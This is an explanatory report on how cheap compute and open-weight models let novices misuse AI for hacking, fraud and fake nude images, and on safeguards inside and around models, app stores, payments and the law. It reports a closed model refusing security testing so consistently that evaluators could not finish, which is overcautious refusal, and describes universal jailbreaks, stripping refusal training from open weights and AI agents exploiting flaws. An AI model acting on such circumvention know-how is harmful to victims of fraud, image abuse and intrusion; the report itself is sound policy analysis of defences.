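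The laboratory result may stay valid longer than RAND's, because better software does not by itself improve a beginner's manual skill. But newer models may make fewer mistakes about materials, and people are gaining practice in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as an estimate of the worst that advanced AI could enable.

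## Computing costs, open models and whether safeguards inside models last

Most makers of narrow harmful applications, like the people in these experiments, use models that somebody else paid to train. They pay only to adapt or run a model, and neither costs much. Hawkins and colleagues estimate, for instance, that one graphics card can tune an image model to a person's likeness in minutes.

Low computing costs let more people try to build narrow harmful applications. Whether a safeguard inside the model can stop them depends largely on who controls the computer running the model.

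### What it costs to run a model

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used hacking tasks to compare two open-weight models from Chinese companies with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. For each pair in the table, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the average cost of the tasks that both models solved every time, at the developers' advertised prices.

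| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model of similar ability | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

These prices would hardly matter to someone with a single target, but ten thousand such tasks would cost $125,000 with Opus 4.5 and $2,800 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The averages leave out the harder tasks, on which one of the models sometimes failed. AISI also ran the open models through other hosting companies, so it may have paid different amounts.

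Some people would rather run a model at home, where no company can see their requests. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run language models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular tests.

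The most capable open models are far too large for one graphics card. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Even in a compressed format that uses half a byte for each parameter, they would take up 1,400 gigabytes, which is the memory of nearly 60 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. A novice who wants such a model will probably use it through a hosting company, which could refuse requests or close accounts. Image models are much smaller, and Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that many ran on a phone or laptop.

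### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how falling costs spread an ability from the richest developers to everyone else. They write the performance *p* of a model as

*p = fₐ(fₕ(i))*

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on computing for training. The function *fₕ* converts that money into a number of calculations at current hardware prices, and *fₐ* converts the calculations into performance with current training methods. Both functions rise over time as hardware gets cheaper and methods improve. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, and more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given amount of spending also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

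In one of their examples, training a program to sort photographs into categories with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The two trends they report are enough to explain most of the fall. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubled about every two years, which would have cut the cost to a quarter. Better methods halved the computing needed about every nine months, which would have cut it to about a fortieth. Together they would have reduced $1,000 to about $6. At that pace, an ability that costs $1 million to train today would cost $1,000 in about five and a half years, although costs for other kinds of model may fall faster or more slowly.

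Because of the performance effect, the largest developers usually reach a new ability first. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a smaller one and an individual, each keeping their spending constant while efficiency improves. The large company is the first to train a model with some dangerous ability, the smaller company follows, and eventually the individual can afford it too. By then the large company has a much better model. In practice, the leaders have also increased their spending faster than everyone else, which widens their lead. Pilz and colleagues allow for exceptions, since some dangerous abilities may first appear in specialised models that need little computing. DeepNude is an example.

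In this version of the argument, people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax that assumption, because developers also sell access to their models or publish the parameters. Others can use a published model without paying to train it, and the developer cannot withdraw it. The maker of a narrow tool therefore has to wait only until somebody publishes a good enough model, rather than years for training costs to fall.

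How good a model must be to cause harm depends on the harm. Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, beyond which a better model is hardly any more useful. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the richest developer has no real advantage at that task. Fake sexual images and cloned voices are probably near such a ceiling, because the image only has to look real and the voice only has to convince someone on the telephone. If so, withholding the newest models would do little to prevent either. In hacking, by contrast, an attacker needs a flaw that the defender has not repaired, so a defender with a better model has a real advantage.

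### How far open models are behind

Several groups estimate how many months the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. AISI gives figures for hacking, and so does *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings. Epoch AI also has a separate figure for general ability. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports an estimate from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

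| Source | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking tests of open models released from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | An index of hacking ability, led among open models by GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | An index of general ability | 4 on average |
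| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, programming, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | General tests of models that fit on one gaming card | 6 to 12 |

AISI's range for 2026 comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. In longer attacks on simulated company networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released the previous November. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain such a long attack.

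Epoch AI's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but this is not good evidence that the gap has widened, because the two groups used different tests and models. The choice of test alone can change an estimate by months. AISI matched DeepSeek V4-Pro's results on the short tasks to a closed model five months older, whereas CAISI put the same model about eight months behind across its five fields.

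Published tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results from public and private tests and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by nearly half. If that is right, an apparent lag of four months could be almost eight. The post adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because people who run them often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies may run a model less well than its developer does.

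The practical effect of a lag of a few months depends on the task. AISI's earlier work suggested that the length of security task a model can complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, a model six months behind would manage tasks about 60 per cent as long as the leader's. However, it may fail completely on a task with a definite threshold. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

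K3 did better on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no active defenders, but an open-weight model can now sometimes carry out a complete attack on a small, poorly protected system.

These estimates are all for language models. None of them applies to images or voices.

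### Safeguards on hosted models

Safeguards do get in people's way. They hindered half of the AI users in RAND's trial, as well as members of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied. When the non-profit SaferAI tried to test Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking tasks, the model refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

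SaferAI's experience also qualifies the estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. UK AISI / CAISI turned off the additional safeguards around the closed American models to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. A criminal may be better off with a weaker open model that complies than with a better closed model that refuses, so for that person the open models may not be behind at all.

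Besides having a model refuse requests, a provider that runs it on its own computers can watch for suspicious use, ban accounts, improve its safeguards after someone defeats them, and withdraw the model. Anthropic detected suspicious use on 832 accounts and banned them, and three criminal chatbots stopped working when OpenAI retired the models behind them. Providers can act quickly once they decide to, as xAI did when it restricted Grok in January 2026. Monitoring also helps researchers, because much of what they know about criminal use of AI comes from companies that could see it happening.

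Providers can also give trusted users access first. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before a model of that ability became widely available. It was one of two closed models that month that accounted for some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen since it began testing. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

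Staged access gave the selected organisations about two months before a model of the same class reached the public, and the safeguards on the public version may extend that advantage. Staged access also leaves a private company to decide who counts as a defender. A small firm is unlikely to be selected, though it benefits if the makers of its software are selected.

Hosted safeguards have limits too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in models from xAI and Google. A provider can fix these only after someone finds them. Monitoring may also come too late to prevent the first misuse, as it did with the fake Biden recording. Finally, the provider has to want safeguards, and xAI did not appear to until the public complained.

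### Refusals in a model that anyone can change

Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it can no longer monitor every user, ban users or withdraw the model. The main safeguard left inside the model is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. AISI reports that people with access to the parameters can often reverse this training easily. Doing so takes some technical knowledge, but one person who has it can share the altered copy with everyone else.

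Open models often have few effective safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that SaferAI set it. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to exploit flaws or attack networks, and AISI met very little resistance when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Professionals ran these tests, not novices, but a novice does not have to find a way around a refusal when a model complies with a direct request.

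A company that publishes a model can still protect the version it hosts. Setting up a large model is hard, so many people will use the hosted version, and safeguards there could stop some casual misuse. They can't stop anyone who runs a copy on another computer. Developers have also started to publish separate filters that others can add to a model. The French company Mistral, for example, released a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in ordinary language. An honest business could use it to keep customers from misusing an open model, but the owner of a nudification app would leave it out.

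### Leaving hacking material out of the training

A developer can try to keep a model from learning a harmful skill instead of teaching it to refuse. In October 2026 Moonshot said it had done this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. Maier explains that Moonshot traced the model's growing hacking ability to security material mixed into the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, when the model learns by trial and error. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

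Moonshot then measured the result with an in-house test of recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux operating system. The model had three attempts per flaw to produce a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The scores below come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
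|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But it reversed only about a sixth of the 57 points that additional training had added to the score since K3. Anyone who downloads the new model still gets a far better hacking tool than K3 was three months earlier.

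Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and the version it released did score below DeepSeek's. Maier reports that Moonshot also argued that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. This is a reasonable case by the standard of marginal risk. But small increases in risk add up, because Moonshot's model now becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

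The experiment is valuable because few developers publish results with and without a safeguard. It suggests that much of a model's hacking ability comes from being good at programming in general, which no developer will want to remove. Leaving material out of the training data might work better for a harm that depends on distinctive examples. An image model that had never learned from nude pictures should be worse at making them. Someone could still restore the ability by fine-tuning, and DeepNude's programmer showed that one person can collect enough pictures. But that should take more work than removing a refusal, since a model that refuses already has the skill.

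Closed models' safeguards may have kept some hacking skill out of open ones, at least for a while. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why K3 was strong in general but weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attacks, so Fable's answers would contain few examples to learn from. If this hypothesis is correct, the protection did not last long, because K3.1 Pro's scores rose steeply within about three months as Moonshot continued training.

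### When the ordinary use and the abuse are the same function

A more basic objection to safeguards inside models is that developers often can't remove a harmful function without removing an ordinary one, because the two are the same. The technique that puts a friend's face into a film scene can also put it on a nude body. Nudification apps replace clothing with the same method that image editors use to fill in a missing background.

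In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, published in May 2026, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng tested how much of this problem app makers have solved. They found 420 apps by searching for "face swap" in Apple's and Google's app stores, and could test the 155 that worked and let users combine any two pictures. They tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body in each app, using four pairs of AI-generated pictures that showed women and men with lighter and darker skin. They behaved like ordinary users and did not try to defeat any filter.

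| Result | Apple | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed all four swaps | 68 | 41 | 109 |
| Blocked some | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Blocked all four | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Apps tested | 85 | 70 | 155 |

About 70 per cent of the apps had no working safeguard against nudity. Another 10 per cent had one that worked inconsistently, and in half of those apps it failed only for people with darker skin. The most popular app in the sample had an inconsistent safeguard, and popular apps were generally no safer than obscure ones.

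None of the apps advertised itself as a way to make nudes, and their descriptions and terms of service did not predict which were safe. About a third of those with terms of service required users to get permission from the people in their pictures, but these apps were no more likely to have a filter. A rule that users have to read, like the box to tick on a voice-cloning site, seems to cost the developer nothing and change very little.

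The study supports the objection in one respect, since a person looking for an abusive tool can use an app that looks entirely innocent. But 30 apps offered face swaps and still refused all the nude pictures. Their makers only had to detect nudity, which a separate filter can do, without teaching a model who had consented or what the user intended. Such a filter also blocks images that the person depicted has agreed to, but that matters little for an app meant for funny pictures of friends.

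The filter also has to run somewhere the developer controls. Of the 98 apps whose privacy policies discussed face data, 81 processed it on remote computers and 17 on the user's device, so most of these developers could add a filter that doesn't run on the user's device. However, face swapping does not require a foundation model, and the developers may have used older, simpler software. If so, no safeguard in a leading company's model would affect them.

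The objection is stronger for harms with no visible sign of abuse. A cloned voice asking a relative for money may sound no different from one reading an audiobook, so a filter would have to judge the words or check whether the person whose voice was cloned had agreed. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that in hacking, an attacker's request can look just like a programmer's. The provider would need to know who was asking, which is one reason for giving powerful hacking models to selected organisations first.

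### What defenders can do with a delay

The usual reply to doubts about whether safeguards last is that they don't have to last forever. Pilz and colleagues say society can build defences during the critical period between when a dangerous ability is discovered and when it spreads to malicious people. They advise governments to require developers to test for such abilities and share what they find. AISI draws the same conclusion from its own estimates. If open models are four to seven months behind the best closed models, defenders using the closed models have roughly that long to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same ability without safeguards.

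How long open models will take to match Mythos Preview is uncertain. With a lag of six to seven months, an open model of similar ability would have been due in October or November 2026. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat so large a jump. They could take longer, because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend for closed models.

A head start of several months helps defenders with flaws they discover themselves, but it helps less once they publish a fix, because the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An organised group could easily afford that, and so could many individuals, though the people who ran the experiment were professionals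 who knew what to ask for. Software makers can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

Many victims, including JADEPUFFER's, do not install patches even when they are available. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos similarly says in The Next Web's article that a ransomware group can change its methods in a week, but a hospital cannot. A delay of six months may achieve very little against attacks on neglected systems unless someone else installs the patches, such as a supplier that updates its customers' software automatically.

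Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems when OpenAI's models broke into them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated. Delangue's argument is more convincing for a technology company, which has people who can use such a system, than for the hospital.

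Extra time helps only if people can use it to protect themselves. Companies can fix their software, and a family can agree to hang up and call back when a relative calls in distress. Someone whose photograph is already online has no comparable precaution, and the image models that people can use to exploit it have been available to download for years.

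## Safeguards around the model: shops, platforms, payments and law

Safeguards can also be placed outside the model, where customers find a harmful tool or where its output reaches a victim. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most defences against misuse belong there. Both also worked on the six-step method for judging marginal risk.

Their main reason is that a model has no reliable information about how somebody will use its output. A phishing email may only mention a deadline and ask the recipient to open a link. The danger lies in the linked page, which is not part of the model's input. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write all emails, including ordinary marketing. If it responds based on the user's likely purpose, it will help some criminals and turn away some honest people. Email scanners and lists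 of known malicious addresses can check the link as well as the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role for companies that host models. An investigator who can read hundreds of requests from one account, perhaps after an attack, has much more evidence than a filter that checks a single request. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

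They also allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. The essay originally treated intimate images of adults made without consent as another exception, but they changed this after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person depicted has agreed. They still think that refusing to make any nudes is often worthwhile, because honest users lose far less than they would if a model refused to write emails. Their view on this harm is close to that of the reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, which argues that some measures belong in the model and others around it.

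A harder objection is that controls outside the model act after the tool exists, and often after somebody has used it. If a website removes a fake nude two days after a complaint, the victim's classmates may already have seen it. Some users are also out of reach of most outside controls. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) describes people who follow shared guides, download free tools and make the images on their own computers. No shop or payment company is involved, so none can refuse to serve them.

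But that route takes equipment and patience. Anyone who lacks them needs a service, and its operator needs hosting, customers and a way to collect money.

### Hosting, sign-in and model-sharing sites

Nudification websites depend on a few ordinary suppliers. Lakatos, an investigative researcher, reviewed 85 of these sites for the publication Indicator. Their source code suggested that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 (about 73 per cent), and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based charity that studies online threats, examined 181 sites in March 2026 and found that Cloudflare served 104 and Vercel served 28, together also about 73 per cent.

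In principle, a handful of suppliers could therefore disrupt most of the market. The Institute found no sign that these suppliers knew what the sites were doing, but they could act once somebody told them. The effect would depend on the service they withdrew. Cloudflare's delivery network speeds up a website and shields it from attempts to overwhelm it, so a site that lost only this service could stay online. Without Google's sign-in button, a site's users would have to create an account another way, which might put off a few of them.

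Operators can also move to another supplier. The Institute warns that the software behind these sites makes them easy to set up again, so one company acting alone would achieve little. Many operators already have spare sites. Among 28 sites the researchers examined closely, shared icons alone pointed to at least 12 groups under common control. Ownership is also hard to trace. None of the 14 companies the researchers identified behind the sites was registered in a single country with transparent ownership.

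The authorities can sometimes act without a site owner's cooperation. In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized web domains that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Seizing a domain disables that address but does not remove copies of the pictures from other sites. Lakatos concludes that moderation, legal action and regulation have closed some nudification services, but that the industry as a whole has adapted.

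Sites where people exchange image models are a separate point of control, because they supply builders as well as users. The main change was Civitai's 2025 ban on models of real people. Users then re-uploaded many of those models elsewhere. Interest in such sites has continued. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the Institute collected 467 posts, mostly from the anonymous forum 4chan, that mentioned one model-hosting site. The posts do not show how many of the models depicted real people, so they can't be used to determine whether the ban reduced abuse. The ban probably made such models harder for casual visitors to find, because people browsing a popular site no longer come across models that have moved to an obscure one.

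### App stores

Apple and Google review every app in their stores and can remove one from sale worldwide. Both prohibit apps that undress people. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, tested their enforcement in January 2026 and again in April, when it published *Dangerous by Design*. For the second test, it searched both stores for seven terms, such as "undress" and "face swap", and tried the first ten results for each with AI-generated photographs of women who do not exist.

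| | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apps found in Apple's store | 47 | 18 of the 46 tested |
| Apps found in Google's store | 55 | 20 of the 49 tested |
| Lifetime downloads of the apps found | 705 million | 483 million |
| Lifetime revenue of the apps found | $117 million | $122 million |
| Removals after the report | More than two dozen by each company | 15 by Apple, 7 by Google |

The download totals do not measure abuse, because many of the apps are general photo editors, video makers or face-swap tools, and most people who downloaded them may never have used them to undress anyone in an image. The Tech Transparency Project also counted apps that made women "scantily clad", including in bikinis. The lower total in April is not evidence of a decline, because the two investigations found different sets of apps.

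The April results are more useful as evidence of how people find these apps. Apple showed an advertisement for one as the first result in three searches. Both stores suggested search terms that led to more of them, nine in Apple's case and two in Google's. Thirty-one of the apps had age ratings that allowed minors to use them. The stores earn money from the advertisements and a share of in-app payments, so they have some reason to act slowly against the apps.

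Pressure changed some products. One app that had undressed a woman in the January test would only put her in a bikini by April, as would another that had swapped faces onto nude bodies. The developer of a third app, built on Grok, said he had not known that it could produce such images, and he tightened the settings after the Tech Transparency Project contacted him. Grok's own apps, which had made explicit images in January, now blocked the testers' attempts.

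The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched both stores in March 2026 with terms that sellers commonly use and still found numerous nudification apps. When it repeated the searches in June, it found none. This is good evidence that the stores can remove openly advertised products, but it is little evidence either way about apps with innocent descriptions, such as the unfiltered face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues found. To find those, a store would have to test what an app does instead of searching its description.

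### Payments and advertising

Cutting off payments seems an efficient way to close a business that sells images for a dollar or less, but the payments may be hard to identify. The Institute found the names or software of ordinary payment companies on many of the 181 sites, including Square on 39 and PayPal on 20, though it did not check whether those companies handled any payments. On the 28 sites it examined closely, it traced the payments and found that what looked like a normal card checkout often went through a cryptocurrency intermediary, which may leave the customer's bank with no easy way to tell what the customer bought.

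At least four of the 28 sites, and most of the nudification bots on the messaging service Telegram, also accepted Telegram's own currency. Customers can buy it through Apple's and Google's stores, so both companies may still process money for nudification after removing the apps. They face the difficulty that Narayanan and Kapoor describe for models, because buyers could spend the currency on anything. Telegram is better placed to act because it runs both the currency and the bots' platform.

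Advertising is easier to observe than payments, but the platforms have not controlled it well. The Institute found more than 600 identical advertisements for one nudification tool on Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025, although Meta, which owns both platforms, had committed to stopping such promotion. Some of the advertisements appeared to have run for months. On X, 3,674 accounts together posted links to a single tool more than 7,000 times between November 2025 and April 2026. In July 2026 the Tech Transparency Project reported that thousands of advertisements for nudification apps carried the name of one of Meta's main advertising partners in China.

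A web-analytics company estimated the sources of visits to the ten busiest websites from December 2025 to February 2026. Its estimates give an idea of what tighter control could achieve.

| How visitors arrived | Visits | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
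| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display advertisements | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

Removing every display advertisement and social media link would have directly stopped only about 6 per cent of these visits. The total effect could be larger, because people who typed in the address may have first seen it in an advertisement.

Search engines sent about four times as many visitors to nudification tools as advertisements and social media combined. The Institute found links to these tools on the first page of results from Google, Bing and Yahoo, while all six chatbots it asked for a list of them refused. Search companies could probably do more, though many of the results were articles recommending the tools, and such articles are harder to recognise than the tools' own websites.

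Some services also pay people to recruit customers. One claims to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions, at rates of up to 40 per cent. If that is true, recruiters brought in at least $6.5 million in sales. Recruiters are another possible target for enforcement because they depend on ordinary platforms to reach an audience.

### The law in December 2026

Several new laws now cover sexual images made without consent, but they apply to different people.

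| Law | Status on 5 December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Signed on 19 May 2025; removal duty enforceable since 19 May 2026 | People who publish the images, and platforms that carry users' content |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Offences in force since 6 February 2026 | People who make the images or ask others to |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Became law on 29 April 2026; police guidance issued on 15 October | People who make or supply nudification tools, and services that must remove images |
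| EU amendment to the AI Act | Ban in application since 2 December 2026 | Companies that supply AI systems, and those who use them to make the images |

The American TAKE IT DOWN Act concentrates on publication. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images, real or synthetic, without consent, as Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan explain in *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). Platforms must offer a clear way to request removal, and must take down the image and any duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The law firm Orrick's guide, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), puts the civil penalty for platforms at $53,088 per violation.

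These duties give victims a remedy they can use without finding the person responsible. But they do not ban the tools or cover images that their makers keep private. The FTC has still tried to use the law against the tools. In May 2026 it sent warning letters to 12 nudification websites, alleging that they had no process for requesting removal (JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026)). A site could in theory fix that and go on selling nudes. In September the agency published instructions for reporting platforms that miss the deadline, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

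British law also covers what happens before an image is shared, including making the image and making the tool. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent has been a crime since February 2026, even if nobody shares the image. The Crime and Policing Act adds offences for providing nudification tools. The Home Office has published guidance for police on these offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), which suggests that they are in force or soon will be. Offences sometimes start months after Parliament approves them.

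Enforcement is the weak point. Since July 2025, sites and apps that host pornography have had to check the ages of British users thoroughly. The Institute found 163 nudification sites that people in the UK could apparently open on 1 April 2026, and only two had age checks. Operators abroad who ignore the rule on age checks may also ignore a ban on their product. App stores and search engines are easier to hold responsible because they have offices and assets in the country. But the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on internet platforms, requires social networks and search engines, and not app stores, to assess the risk of illegal content. The Institute wants ministers to change this.

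The EU's ban is the broadest. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, shows that the amendment entered into force on 27 July, and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) shows that the ban took effect on 2 December. According to the introductory notes to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a supplier breaks the law by offering a system intended to make intimate images without consent, or one that foreseeably and repeatably makes them and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it.

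The second situation matters most for general-purpose products. A company can no longer escape responsibility by describing its app as a toy for funny pictures. The notes list possible safeguards, including filters, refusal training, abuse detection and a way to report misuse. Under the notes, a safeguard is judged partly by the state of the art. Since some face-swap apps already block nude pictures, a competitor with no filter would find it hard to argue that a filter was impractical.

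But the ban covers only realistic pictures of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so many of the bikini pictures that Grok posted in January would fall outside it. Developers of open-weight models must take reasonable precautions, but the notes refer to misuse that people can achieve "without significant technical modification", so courts may have to decide whether fine-tuning counts as significant. The original AI Act did not treat people who use a system for purely personal purposes as "deployers", its term for users with legal duties. National criminal law is therefore likely to matter more for a teenager who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph.

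In *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, Jarovsky (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The €35 million maximum applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, which probably includes every specialist nudification service. The fine would be hard to collect from an owner nobody can identify, so it is a more credible threat to large companies whose general products people misuse.

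A ban on tools can also be too broad. Minnesota passed its own ban on nudification technology, and by the end of July 2026 xAI had sued to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026) condemns both the apps and Grok but thinks xAI has a good case because the law is so broadly drafted. American courts protect speech strongly, so a rule against publishing a particular image of a real person may survive a challenge more easily than a rule against software that could make one.

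### Defences against fraud and malware

None of these image laws covers the use of a cloned voice to ask for money. Companies that sell voice cloning could check consent more carefully, but a fraudster can choose the least careful one. There are better opportunities to stop the fraud at later stages.

The table below adds defences to the earlier hypothetical example of a novice using AI to commit fraud. Each calculation multiplies the novice's chances of making the tool, deceiving a victim and collecting the money.

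| Change to the invented case | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 18% |
| AI refuses to help, so the novice buys a kit | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 16% |
| Call-back checks halve the chance of deceiving a victim | 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.4 | 9% |
| Payment delays also halve the chance of collecting the money | 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.2 | 4.5% |

Even if the model refused every such request, it would achieve little here because the fraudster has a good substitute. The call-back check works whether the fraudster uses a cloned voice, a human mimic or a bought kit.

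In a call-back check, the person who receives an urgent request hangs up and rings the supposed caller on a number they already have. The check works however convincing the voice clone is, and it would very likely have exposed the 2019 fraud against the British energy firm. But people have to remember the check while frightened, and the caller will try to stop them from making it.

A payment delay gives the victim time to have second thoughts. If the energy firm's bank had held the first transfer until the chief executive became suspicious, he might have been able to cancel it. Delays also inconvenience everyone with an honest reason to pay quickly, so banks have good reason to delay only unusual payments. The support for both defences comes from cases like these and from how the frauds work, not from a measured fall in losses.

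Platforms could also stop some frauds before the first conversation with a victim, for example by refusing to carry the fake celebrity videos that investment fraudsters use. Newsroom America (2026) reported in September that the FTC was considering action against advertising systems that may spread impersonation scams, although the agency had only asked for public comment. Such action would shift some responsibility from the people who fall for an advertisement to the companies paid to show it.

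Ordinary defences are often the most useful against malware. Installing an available update would have fixed the flaw that JADEPUFFER's agent used to get in, and a second login step would have protected the firewalls that Amazon's intruder entered, however capable the attacker's AI was. Neither measure would have guaranteed safety, since JADEPUFFER's operator apparently already had a password for the database server and might have found another way to reach it.

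Companies also have to install updates quickly, because AI can help attackers use a published fix to exploit the flaw it repairs. Backups that an intruder cannot reach from the company's main network protect the company even after an attack succeeds. They would be especially valuable if the attacker were a careless novice who lost the decryption key.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that defences of this kind place a heavy burden on the rest of society. Families have to be suspicious of familiar voices, and small firms have to maintain their systems as carefully as large ones. They think developers should bear some of that burden because developers profit from AI's beneficial uses, but know of no legal way to make them do so.

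### Displacement and the choice of control

Any of these controls may just move the abuse elsewhere. This has happened repeatedly with sexual images. Users re-uploaded banned models, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports that new nudification bots quickly replace those that Telegram removes. Some bots tell customers in advance where to go if the bot disappears.

Displacement is not always complete. The Institute counted more than 428,000 public posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. Most came around the turn of the year. After X restricted the function, the number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Some of these people may have moved to private tools, where nobody could count their requests. But someone who copied a request from another person's post is less determined than someone who subscribes to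 a specialist website, and is more likely to give up when the easy option disappears.

Controls on app stores, search results, advertising and general-purpose chatbots are most useful against sexual images, because many of the people who make them act casually and need only one working tool, and because the victim has no later chance to prevent the harm. The same controls would do less against fraud and extortion. People who expect to earn thousands of dollars have a strong reason to look for another supplier, but they still have to deal with a victim and, usually, a bank, either of which may be able to stop the crime.

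Shops and payment companies cannot reach people who use open image models at home, so the criminal law is the main outside control on them. It may work better against them than against the owners of nudification websites. Many fakes depict people who are not celebrities, and the person responsible is sometimes a classmate, colleague or former partner. Police are much more likely to identify someone the victim knows than an anonymous company with addresses in several countries.
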